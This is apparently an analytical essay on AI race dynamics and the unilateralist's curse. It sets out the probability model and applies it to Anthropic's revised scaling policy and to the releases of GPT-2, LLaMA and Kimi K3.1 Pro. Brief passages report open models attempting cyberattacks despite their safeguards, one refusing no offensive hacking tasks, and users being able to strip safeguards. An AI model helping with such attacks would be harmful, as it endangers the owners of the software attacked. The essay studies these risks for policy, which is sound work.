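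Anthropic's policy of September 2023 implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks of a new model acceptably low. It dropped this implied commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

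The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises a delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, which Anthropic would then match or exceed.

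Anthropic promises more caution the bigger its lead. This closely matches the public-information case of the 2013 model, where the leader's safety equals its margin divided by enmity. The match is not fully independent evidence, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, used to run Open Philanthropy and had known the arguments about racing for years.

The change was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the original 2023 pledge had an escape clause for an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that competition was not the only reason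 for the rewrite. The old policy required very expensive measures once Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave the company an incentive not to notice when one had.

Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected pressure from rivals in the future. It did not lower any protection it already had, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals overtook it, "has not yet arisen". The decision fits the model, in which teams respond to what they expect others to do, but it is weaker evidence than a company removing a safeguard because a rival had overtaken it.

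The evidence on testing is thinner. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews can be worse, but OpenAI was also automating many of its tests, and it is unclear from second-hand reports which effect was larger.

Governments have used the same reasoning. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order to create a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. He said the US was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that a White House ally of the industry had also opposed the order, so the race may have been only part of the reason. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June.

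### Competition that did not lower safety

In the model, every precaution is a disadvantage. In real markets, precautions can also attract customers, reassure regulators and prevent lawsuits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as getting AI companies to compete on safety, a "race to the top".

There is some evidence that this works. After Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on them. Anthropic has since promised to make a serious effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has, if it can do so at a similar cost. It also kept Mythos from the general public for months despite intense competition, which would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom.

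But adopting a policy is much easier than delaying a product. Competition can improve safety where customers notice failures, such as a chatbot insulting them or leaking their data, but they cannot see whether a developer has spent another three months checking for a rare catastrophe. The model therefore fits best where precautions are slow and expensive and mostly benefit other people.

Amodei argued in his September 2026 essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader can be cautious at less risk than anyone else, and a slowdown that binds everybody protects its lead. Amodei may be sincere, but his position is also what the 2013 model predicts for a team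 in front. It is a hopeful sign that three companies agree they should all slow down, though *Racing to Ruin* suggests that it is hard to check whether the others have done so.

### From racing to harm

There is good evidence that AI developers race, and fair evidence that racing weakens their safety commitments. Showing that racing has caused harm would require finding a precaution that a developer skipped because of a rival, and an accident that the precaution would have prevented. The policy changes don't show that a developer skipped a precaution for this reason, and the reports of shorter testing barely do.

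The absence of a catastrophe is not much evidence either. In the 2013 model, the disaster comes when a team finishes building an AI powerful enough to transform the world, and no team has done so yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of two other dangers, neither of which has happened: a race could push states to automate nuclear decisions, and fear of a rival's progress could start a war.

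Two leading developers wrote safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account, which supports the weaker version of the claim. The pressure described in 2013 would look unimportant if safety policies had ignored competitors, or if Anthropic had kept its implied promise to pause as its rivals caught up.

An actual case of racing that killed people has to come from outside AI. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the US was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons. The US had in fact already shut down its programme, so the Soviet Union was racing against nobody. An accident at a Soviet laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say killed more than 100 people.

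### Imagined races

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes several such mistakes. The scientists who urged the US to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Hitler. But Germany decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. German officials thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller had raised the same fear in America. His colleagues calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and they tested the bomb while still somewhat worried.

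In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

These cases support the part of the claim about race dynamics, since they show that people who merely believe they are in a race will take great risks to win it. They weaken the idea that ignorance is safest, since the Americans would not have built missiles so fast had they known they were far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as their example of a wide gap that secrecy made dangerous, though they offer only one historical case for each situation in their model. Better information doesn't always stop a buildup, however. By 1965, four years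 after learning that it was far ahead, the US had more than 1,000 missiles.

### Are the United States and China in a race?

AI companies clearly compete, but people disagree about whether the US and Chinese governments are in a race, partly because they disagree about what the winner would gain. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan about winning the race. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that this treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and one winner. He argues that neither country can achieve true dominance.

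If he is right, the two countries are exaggerating how much they would lose by coming second. In the model, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for two rivals with *µ* = 1 from 67% to 42% when everything is public, and from 50% to zero when nobody knows anything. But a contest without a finish line also gives the country in second place many more chances to cause an accident, which raised the risk in the later model.

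Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, Mateusz found little sign that China was trying to win the race that Americans describe. China's leaders wanted to lead in AI and use it to strengthen their economy and army, but AI was one priority among many, and they seemed more interested in particular applications than in building a machine that could do everything. A US congressional commission had nevertheless recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Critics noted that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage. Mateusz warned that such a programme might provoke China into a race.

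China's public statements also reject the idea of an AI race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry becoming permanent confrontation. The article shows how Beijing wants to appear, but a government racing in secret would publish the same thing.

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted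 to preserve America's lead. A channel for reporting incidents doesn't slow either country down, so agreeing to one reveals little about whether they would accept a limit that did.

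## The unilateralist's curse as a model

The third claim is that people can do harm even when they all want the same thing, unlike teams in an AI race, who endanger everybody because each wants to win. If several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the step is taken too often. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. People usually cite the 2016 journal version, but the claim belongs to the early period, since a technical note by their colleague Stuart Armstrong, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012), already cites the paper as "in preparation".

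### The formula

Suppose that any of *N* countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. The true value of doing so, *V*, is the same whichever country does it, and is positive if the world would be better off. No country knows *V*. Each has an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, independent of the other countries' errors, and sprays if its estimate is above zero.

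If *V* is negative, a country correctly holds back as long as its error is no larger than −*V*. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is at most *x*. Then one country holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), all of them hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

The table applies this formula to errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with about two thirds of values between −1 and 1.

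| True value (*V*) | 1 agent | 4 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 37% |

In the middle row, every agent judges correctly 84% of the time and none leans towards acting. Yet the chance that at least one wrongly acts is about 50% with four agents, and with twenty it is almost certain. By contrast, if the action is good (*V* is +1), the chance that all five agents wrongly hold back is about 1 in 10,000.

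The low probabilities in the bottom row rest on the assumption that people judge disasters as accurately as they judge small harms, and so rarely mistake a terrible idea for a good one. Under that assumption, the expected harm with five agents (the probability times the size of the loss) is 0.58 when *V* is −1 but only 0.22 when it is −2. If people's errors are twice as large when *V* is −2, the probability rises to 58%, the same as when *V* is −1, and the expected harm rises to 1.16.

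### The winner's curse

Economists knew a similar problem from auctions. Several companies bid for an oil field, each with its own estimate of how much oil it holds. The average estimate may be about right, but the company with the highest estimate wins, and it probably pays too much. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 too high. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists studies that found this "winner's curse" in sales of mineral and book rights and in baseball's free-agent market.

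The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the losses fall on different people. A company that overbids loses its own money, so it has good reason to bid lower next time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. A country that wrongly cools the planet spreads the loss over everyone and may never get a second try, so there is less reason to expect it to learn.

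### When any one party can say no

The curse also works in reverse. If an action needs everybody's consent, the most pessimistic party decides, and good actions happen too rarely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes only serve a country's own interests, but others may reflect an honest disagreement about what would do good.

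The two cases are the ends of a scale. With five agents and the same errors as before, the results depend on how many of them have to be in favour:

| Agents who must favour the action | A bad action (*V* = −1) goes ahead | A good action (*V* = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring unanimity therefore replaces one curse with the other, so it makes sense only if a mistaken action would be much worse than a missed opportunity. Most of the protection comes from requiring a second signature, which cuts the risk of a bad action from 58% to 18% and blocks almost no good ones.

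### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas proposed a "principle of conformity" for people who act for the common good and could each take or block an action alone. They should become less willing to do either, by just enough that the group no longer errs in one direction. They can do this in three ways.

The obvious remedy is for the agents to talk to each other. If they share their evidence and reasoning, they may come to agree, and even if they don't, each will probably judge better. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigners for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a harmful plan correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is 35%. If criticism from inside and outside cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%. But talking takes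 time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes they can't talk because the dispute is about whether to reveal dangerous information.

An agent who can't consult anybody can still discount its own estimate. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case everybody else probably valued the action less. So it should ask what the action is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders at an auction bid below their estimates for the same reason.

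Bostrom and colleagues calculated how large the discount should be when the true values of possible actions also follow a standard normal distribution. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four agents and an action with *V* = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone acts from 50% to 9%. But the group then misses a good action with *V* = +1 about 6% of the time, instead of almost never. The agents also have to know roughly how many others could act, and few real decisions are quantified this way.

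The remaining option is for an agent to keep its own opinion but defer in its actions to a law, a vote or a particular person. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five agents may decide, a bad action with *V* = −1 goes ahead 16% of the time instead of 58%. Under a majority vote, it goes ahead 3% of the time. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

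Deferring to laws or votes also has problems. If each country sets its own law, the countries become the agents, and the most permissive one decides. It is also unclear who should vote. Agents who thought an action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can act would favour its supporters.

### Do sensible people need the warning?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the formula describes naive agents, who act on their own impressions without considering why nobody else has acted. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each one's impression is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their own impressions, a bad paper would be published 99% of the time.

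A thoughtful scientist who likes the paper would reason that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent. If they are following their impressions, all 14 must dislike the paper, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever they think. She then can't infer anything from their silence and should trust her own impression after all. The scientists can avoid this circular reasoning if each one who likes the paper publishes with a probability of about 15%. Armstrong had proved in 2012 that when identical agents follow the best strategy they can share, none can do better by deviating from it.

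With this strategy, a bad paper comes out 43% of the time and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. Adding more scientists barely changes these numbers, whereas with naive scientists it makes publication ever more likely. So rational agents escape the worst of the curse, but they still have a good reason to talk to each other, because a majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

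Experiments suggest that most people are closer to the naive agents. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants usually acted too often, but their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome made them more careful, especially when the stakes were high and only a few people could act.

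In one of the games, a prize is in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B, and each member gets a private clue of known reliability. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava simulated this game with a rule for human players based on the experimental data. In a group of three, the typical simulated player insists on B if the clue is at least 76% reliable, close to the best threshold of about 75%. In a group of 30, the best threshold is about 95%, but the typical player stays at 76%. People seem to be reasonably cautious in small groups but don't become more cautious as the group grows.

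### When the assumptions fail

The formula is arithmetic, so events can't refute it. They can only show whether real decisions resemble the model, and three of the model's assumptions are often false.

The model assumes that agents' errors are independent, but people read the same reports and listen to the same experts, so their mistakes overlap. This overlap weakens both the curse and its best remedy, majority voting. If all errors were identical, any number of agents would behave like one. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared source and *V* = −1, the chance of a mistake falls from 58% to 41% with five agents, and from 97% to 65% with twenty. But the chance that a majority vote among the five is mistaken rises from 3% to 11%, because the voters now tend to be wrong together. When a large majority has taken its opinion from one adviser, its vote is little more reliable than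 that adviser's opinion.

**A shared goal.** If each agent also gains a private benefit of 0.5 by acting, it will treat an action with *V* = −1 as though *V* were −0.5. With five agents, the risk that at least one acts then rises from 58% to 84%. Telling an agent that it has probably overestimated the common good won't stop it from acting for private gain, and it has no wish to defer to a vote, so a law or a penalty is needed to deter it.

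**No bias towards inaction.** In most groups, a person who acts alone risks losing friends, funding or a job. If this makes each of four agents hold back until its estimate of *V* reaches 1, they are already using the best threshold. If they then read the paper and raised the threshold to 2, they would miss a good action with *V* = +1 half the time instead of 6% of the time. But a fixed amount of reluctance protects only small groups. With a threshold of 1 and a hundred agents, a bad action with *V* = −1 still goes ahead 90% of the time.

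### Does history favour conformity?

Bostrom and his co-authors admitted that history does not clearly support them. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. In the 2013 paper, they observe that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and call this "embarrassing". The journal version drops Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

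"The Unilateralist's Curse" (2013) offers several explanations for why defying the consensus seems to have worked well in the past. Perhaps people remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the others. Perhaps humanity was lucky, having in effect made one large bet on science that paid off. Or perhaps past societies were so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. According to the paper, if the cause was luck, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, but if it was deference and societies are still too deferential, adopting the principle could make things worse.

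They also suggested that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public, which might have approved. This reconciles the example with the principle, but if insiders would vote no and outsiders yes, the result depends on who is given a vote, and a determined leaker can choose voters who agree with him.

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that the deference still exists, and that loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back. He says that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas, and that people already understand the danger where caution is needed, as with weapons technology.

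His argument about existing pressure is good, and the numbers above show how much it could matter. His examples are weaker. They include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The model is about people who share goals but misjudge the best way to reach them, so it doesn't apply to Schindler and Tubman, whose opponents had different goals. People also don't always see the danger in advance. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

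Armstrong had suggested a narrower claim in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepted the model but thought society usually copes with the problem. A chemist can safely put forward a doubtful drug because years of testing will follow. An entrepreneur can pursue an idea that most people consider worthless because markets need such attempts, even though most fail. In his view, the curse matters where no such safeguards exist, namely for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups.

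This is a better guide than a general rule of conformity, and it answers much of Hornbein's case in advance. It can also be tested against events. If it is right, harm from well-meaning people acting alone should be concentrated where nobody reviews their decisions.

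## Release and publication decisions under the unilateralist's curse

An AI developer can usually put a model's weights on the internet without asking anyone's permission. If Armstrong was right that the curse does its damage where nobody reviews decisions, releases of AI models are a good place to look for it. But the curse is a good guide to a release only under four conditions:

- Several actors could each release something equivalent.
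- Nobody can undo the release.
- The actors all want what is best for the world, but disagree about whether the release would help.
- They form their opinions at least partly independently.

It is easy to tell whether a developer can undo a release. A developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, or code and methods it has published. It can withdraw a model the same day if the model runs only on its own servers, so the curse has little relevance to most chatbots. It is much harder to find out who else could act and what they want.

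### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code, because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a copy, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issue. It called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

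The staff had other motives too. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews at OpenAI, quotes a senior employee who described the decision as partly symbolic. The employee's reasoning was that progress was fast, and that if researchers didn't start changing their habits while this still looked like a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it mattered. The company had also noticed that Google was working on similar systems, and it wanted to frame the discussion first. So OpenAI could have thought GPT-2 fairly harmless and still withheld it, whereas the theory assumes that each actor only estimates whether a release would do good.

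OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. The pauses gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each size, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size copy. The developers of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had also withheld their largest versions. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

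Connor Leahy, a student, nearly undid OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. He spent about 200 hours building a copy with free computing from Google, announced that he would publish it, and asked people to talk him out of it. An hour with OpenAI's staff did not change his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of MIRI convinced him that someone would eventually build something dangerous and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. *The hacker learns to trust*, a post on LessWrong, presents this as the way to avoid the curse. However, Leahy's copy was weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released, so withholding the copy did not protect anyone.

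Within days of OpenAI's August report, a team at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the work cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and that two master's students with no experience of language models could do it. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to counter machine-written text. They had adapted Grover's code and used a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI and Grover's developers had both kept their largest models private but published enough to make the next team's work cheaper.

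At least six groups had made copies by then, and a release by one of them was enough to decide the outcome for all. This fits the unilateralist's curse, except that the release does not seem to have been a mistake. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the August version (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). If publishing GPT-2 did no harm, the most optimistic group judged the risk correctly and the others were too cautious. OpenAI's restraint had kept a full-size model off the internet for about six months.

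Some critics had called the announcement a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted staged release for Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Shevlane attributes part of the hostility to the fact that AI research advances in small steps by many teams. It is hard to say which step makes a model dangerous, and a company that says its own model is dangerous also implies that the model is impressive.

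The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that AI research can only progress sustainably if developers consider misuse before they release anything. That argument supports considering misuse in general better than it supports withholding GPT-2. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) estimates that training a similar model by then cost about $20, or 2,500 times less than the Brown team's estimate. He also quotes Jack Clark, who had defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director and later reflected that people, like traders, can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

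### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

Meta had tried to find a middle way between secrecy and openness, but everyone who received the weights could release them. If each recipient had a 99.9% chance of keeping the files private (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be 63% with 1,000 recipients and 0.4% with four, the number of outside research organisations that OpenAI had brought in to analyse GPT-2. Limited access therefore works only with a small number of recipients, even if almost all of them are trustworthy.

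Nobody knows whether the person who posted the link thought it would benefit the world. If not, the leak still fits the curse's prediction that a release becomes more likely as more people are able to make it alone, but it lacks the good intentions that the curse assumes.

Meta then chose to release its models openly, with Llama 2 in July 2023 and two more releases within a year (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). SemiAnalysis, in *Are open models catching up*, calls Llama 2's largest version the first open model to approach the frontier. In a July 2024 letter, which Lambert (2026) recommends in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* as one of the clearest statements of Meta's thinking, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer and would spread the benefits of AI. He also wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, and that giving its models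 away cost it little because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

The unilateralist's curse is a weak explanation for a company's decision to publish when it has a commercial reason to do so, since it might publish even if it had judged the public benefit perfectly.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its weights became public on 4 November. During training, the model had steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the training tasks. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

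Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts removed about a sixth of the 57 points that the new training would have added.

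The value of the cuts depends on what else people could already download. Moonshot reported that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The uncut Kimi would have beaten it by about five points, while the released Kimi scored about five points below it. So on this test, the cuts kept Moonshot from giving attackers something better than they could get from DeepSeek.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company defended the release with a different comparison, pointing out that closed models already on the market for at least three months were stronger. It said it aims never to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of the best existing models, open or closed. The comparison with closed models is a weaker argument, because their developers can monitor users, block them and improve safeguards later. When CAISI,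 the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Even with the better comparison, a rule of never going beyond what is already available lets the least cautious open developer set the limit for all the others. If DeepSeek's next open model scores 95%, Moonshot may release one that scores 94%. The rule prevents only releases that go further than every existing open model, so the unilateralist's curse still affects where the limit is set.

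Moonshot's restraint also took away little that customers pay for. The released model scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement. Moonshot must have begun the work earlier, but it may have expected the rules.

### How much time restraint buys

A developer that holds something back delays it only until somebody else releases an equivalent. Suppose each rival is equally likely to do so at any time in the next 12 months, independently of the others. With *k* rivals, the average wait for the first release is 12/(*k* + 1) months, which is six months with one rival, two months with five, and one month with eleven.

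The same formula shows why persuading people one at a time is frustrating. If one of five rivals agrees never to release, the average delay grows from 2 months to 2.4, an increase of about 12 days. If four of them agree, it grows to 6 months. Most of the benefit of coordination comes from winning over the last few holdouts, who are likely to be the hardest to persuade. Leahy's decision not to release his copy would have caused little delay even if the copy had worked, because the Brown team was on its way to releasing its own.

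Open-weight models are now a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap was already short in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

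The gap in cybersecurity may be closing. AISI, the British government's testing institute, estimated it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026.

All these figures count from the day a closed model became publicly available. Developers often have stronger models in private, so an open version may arrive more than six months after a company first has a capability. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open models has made it irrelevant whether Anthropic should have held Mythos back. This is true if the aim was to keep such capabilities away from attackers for good, but the debate still matters if the aim was to give defenders a few months, since they did get that time.

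### Honest disagreement and self-interest

The curse is a more likely explanation for a release if the developer would have held back once convinced that the release was slightly bad for the world. The theory was made for cases like Leahy's and the Brown team's. Leahy had little to gain except recognition, and he changed his plans when somebody gave him a good argument. The Brown team also gave public-spirited reasons, and there is no sign that it had anything to sell.

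Meta and Moonshot have competitive reasons to release open weights, which win them developers and weaken competitors that charge for access. Moonshot also competes in a market that the American and Chinese governments treat as a matter of national rivalry. Warnings about the unilateralist's curse don't remove these motives, so the remedies are rules, liability and customers who care about safety.

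The actors' judgments may also not be independent. In 2019, everyone who considered releasing a copy of GPT-2 had read the same announcement and paper from OpenAI, so any agreement among them added little evidence.

### Open release and shared rules

The theory of the curse includes an argument for openness, since requiring every developer's consent would block many good releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes some of the benefits of open models. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. They did not have to ask permission, and they could not have rented what they needed. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and Moonshot argues that they help organisations secure old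 software that is rarely reviewed.

The case against publishing model weights is that developers can then no longer monitor use, repair a safeguard or cut off an attacker. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that testers set it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove any safeguards a model has.

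These arguments are mostly about different capabilities. A farmer does not need a model that can break into the Linux kernel, and a security team that does need one could get it under supervision. That favours rules about particular dangerous capabilities over rules about openness in general. Moonshot's experiment is encouraging because it shows that a developer can partly remove a capability and keep the model competitive, but a discouraging amount of the capability survived.

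Researchers are somewhat sympathetic to shared rules on publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked whether institutions should discuss the ethics of a paper before publishing it, and respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree. Support for requiring researchers to share their work was lower for code, training data and trained models, which others need to reproduce a result. By then, one large conference had rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

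Binding rules on open models are rarer. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China's draft controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. A rule in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to publish, and weights can be sent across borders within hours, so the countries with the strongest open developers, at present mainly China and the US, would have to agree. Two governments are easier to coordinate than hundreds of laboratories, though these two have more to disagree about.

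### Advice for a careful developer

A developer who notices that many others could release the same thing can draw opposite conclusions. The Brown team concluded that its own release would hardly matter. Someone who had read Bostrom and his co-authors would wonder why the others had not released it, and whether they knew of a reason not to.

Both points can be right, because they answer different questions. Suppose a release does 10 units of harm and 6 units of good each month, and somebody else will publish in two months whatever happens. Publishing now then adds 20 units of harm and 12 of good. The certainty that others will follow makes the decision less important, but it does not turn a bad release into a good one. The silence of others, on the other hand, is evidence about whether the release is good or bad in the first place. (A company's advantage from being first does not shrink in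 the same way, which may be why "someone else will do it anyway" is so popular with companies.)

Other developers' silence is evidence against releasing a model only if they could have released one and chose not to. In 2019 this was hard to find out. OpenAI noted that conversations with groups that had replicated GPT-2 were awkward because they concerned confidential systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. A student with a working replica had no way to learn that at least five other groups had one and were withholding it. A confidential register where developers could record such decisions would help more than further advice to be humble.

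Before committing to a release date, a careful developer should consult people who are likely to disagree. Leahy's public appeal worked better than his private talk with OpenAI because it reached Shlegeris, whose argument persuaded Leahy. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* summed up the right attitude as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". People should form their own opinions, since a group of independent thinkers catches more errors, but they should not act on those opinions alone when the step is permanent.

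The developer should also compare the model with what anyone can already download, and treat published methods and code as part of the release. Where possible, it should start with a step it can reverse, such as offering the model on its own servers or to a few partners. Delay is also reversible, because the developer can end it at any time. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months, and before the final decision it had studies of the model's misuse, the credibility of its output and the difficulty of detecting that output.

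## Warnings that AI developers would be robbed

In June 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser warned in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that the theft of unpublished model weights was likely to become a serious problem for AI developers. Both worked on global catastrophic risk (GCR) at Open Philanthropy, and their post was partly a job advertisement for a profession that barely existed.

### The warning of 2019

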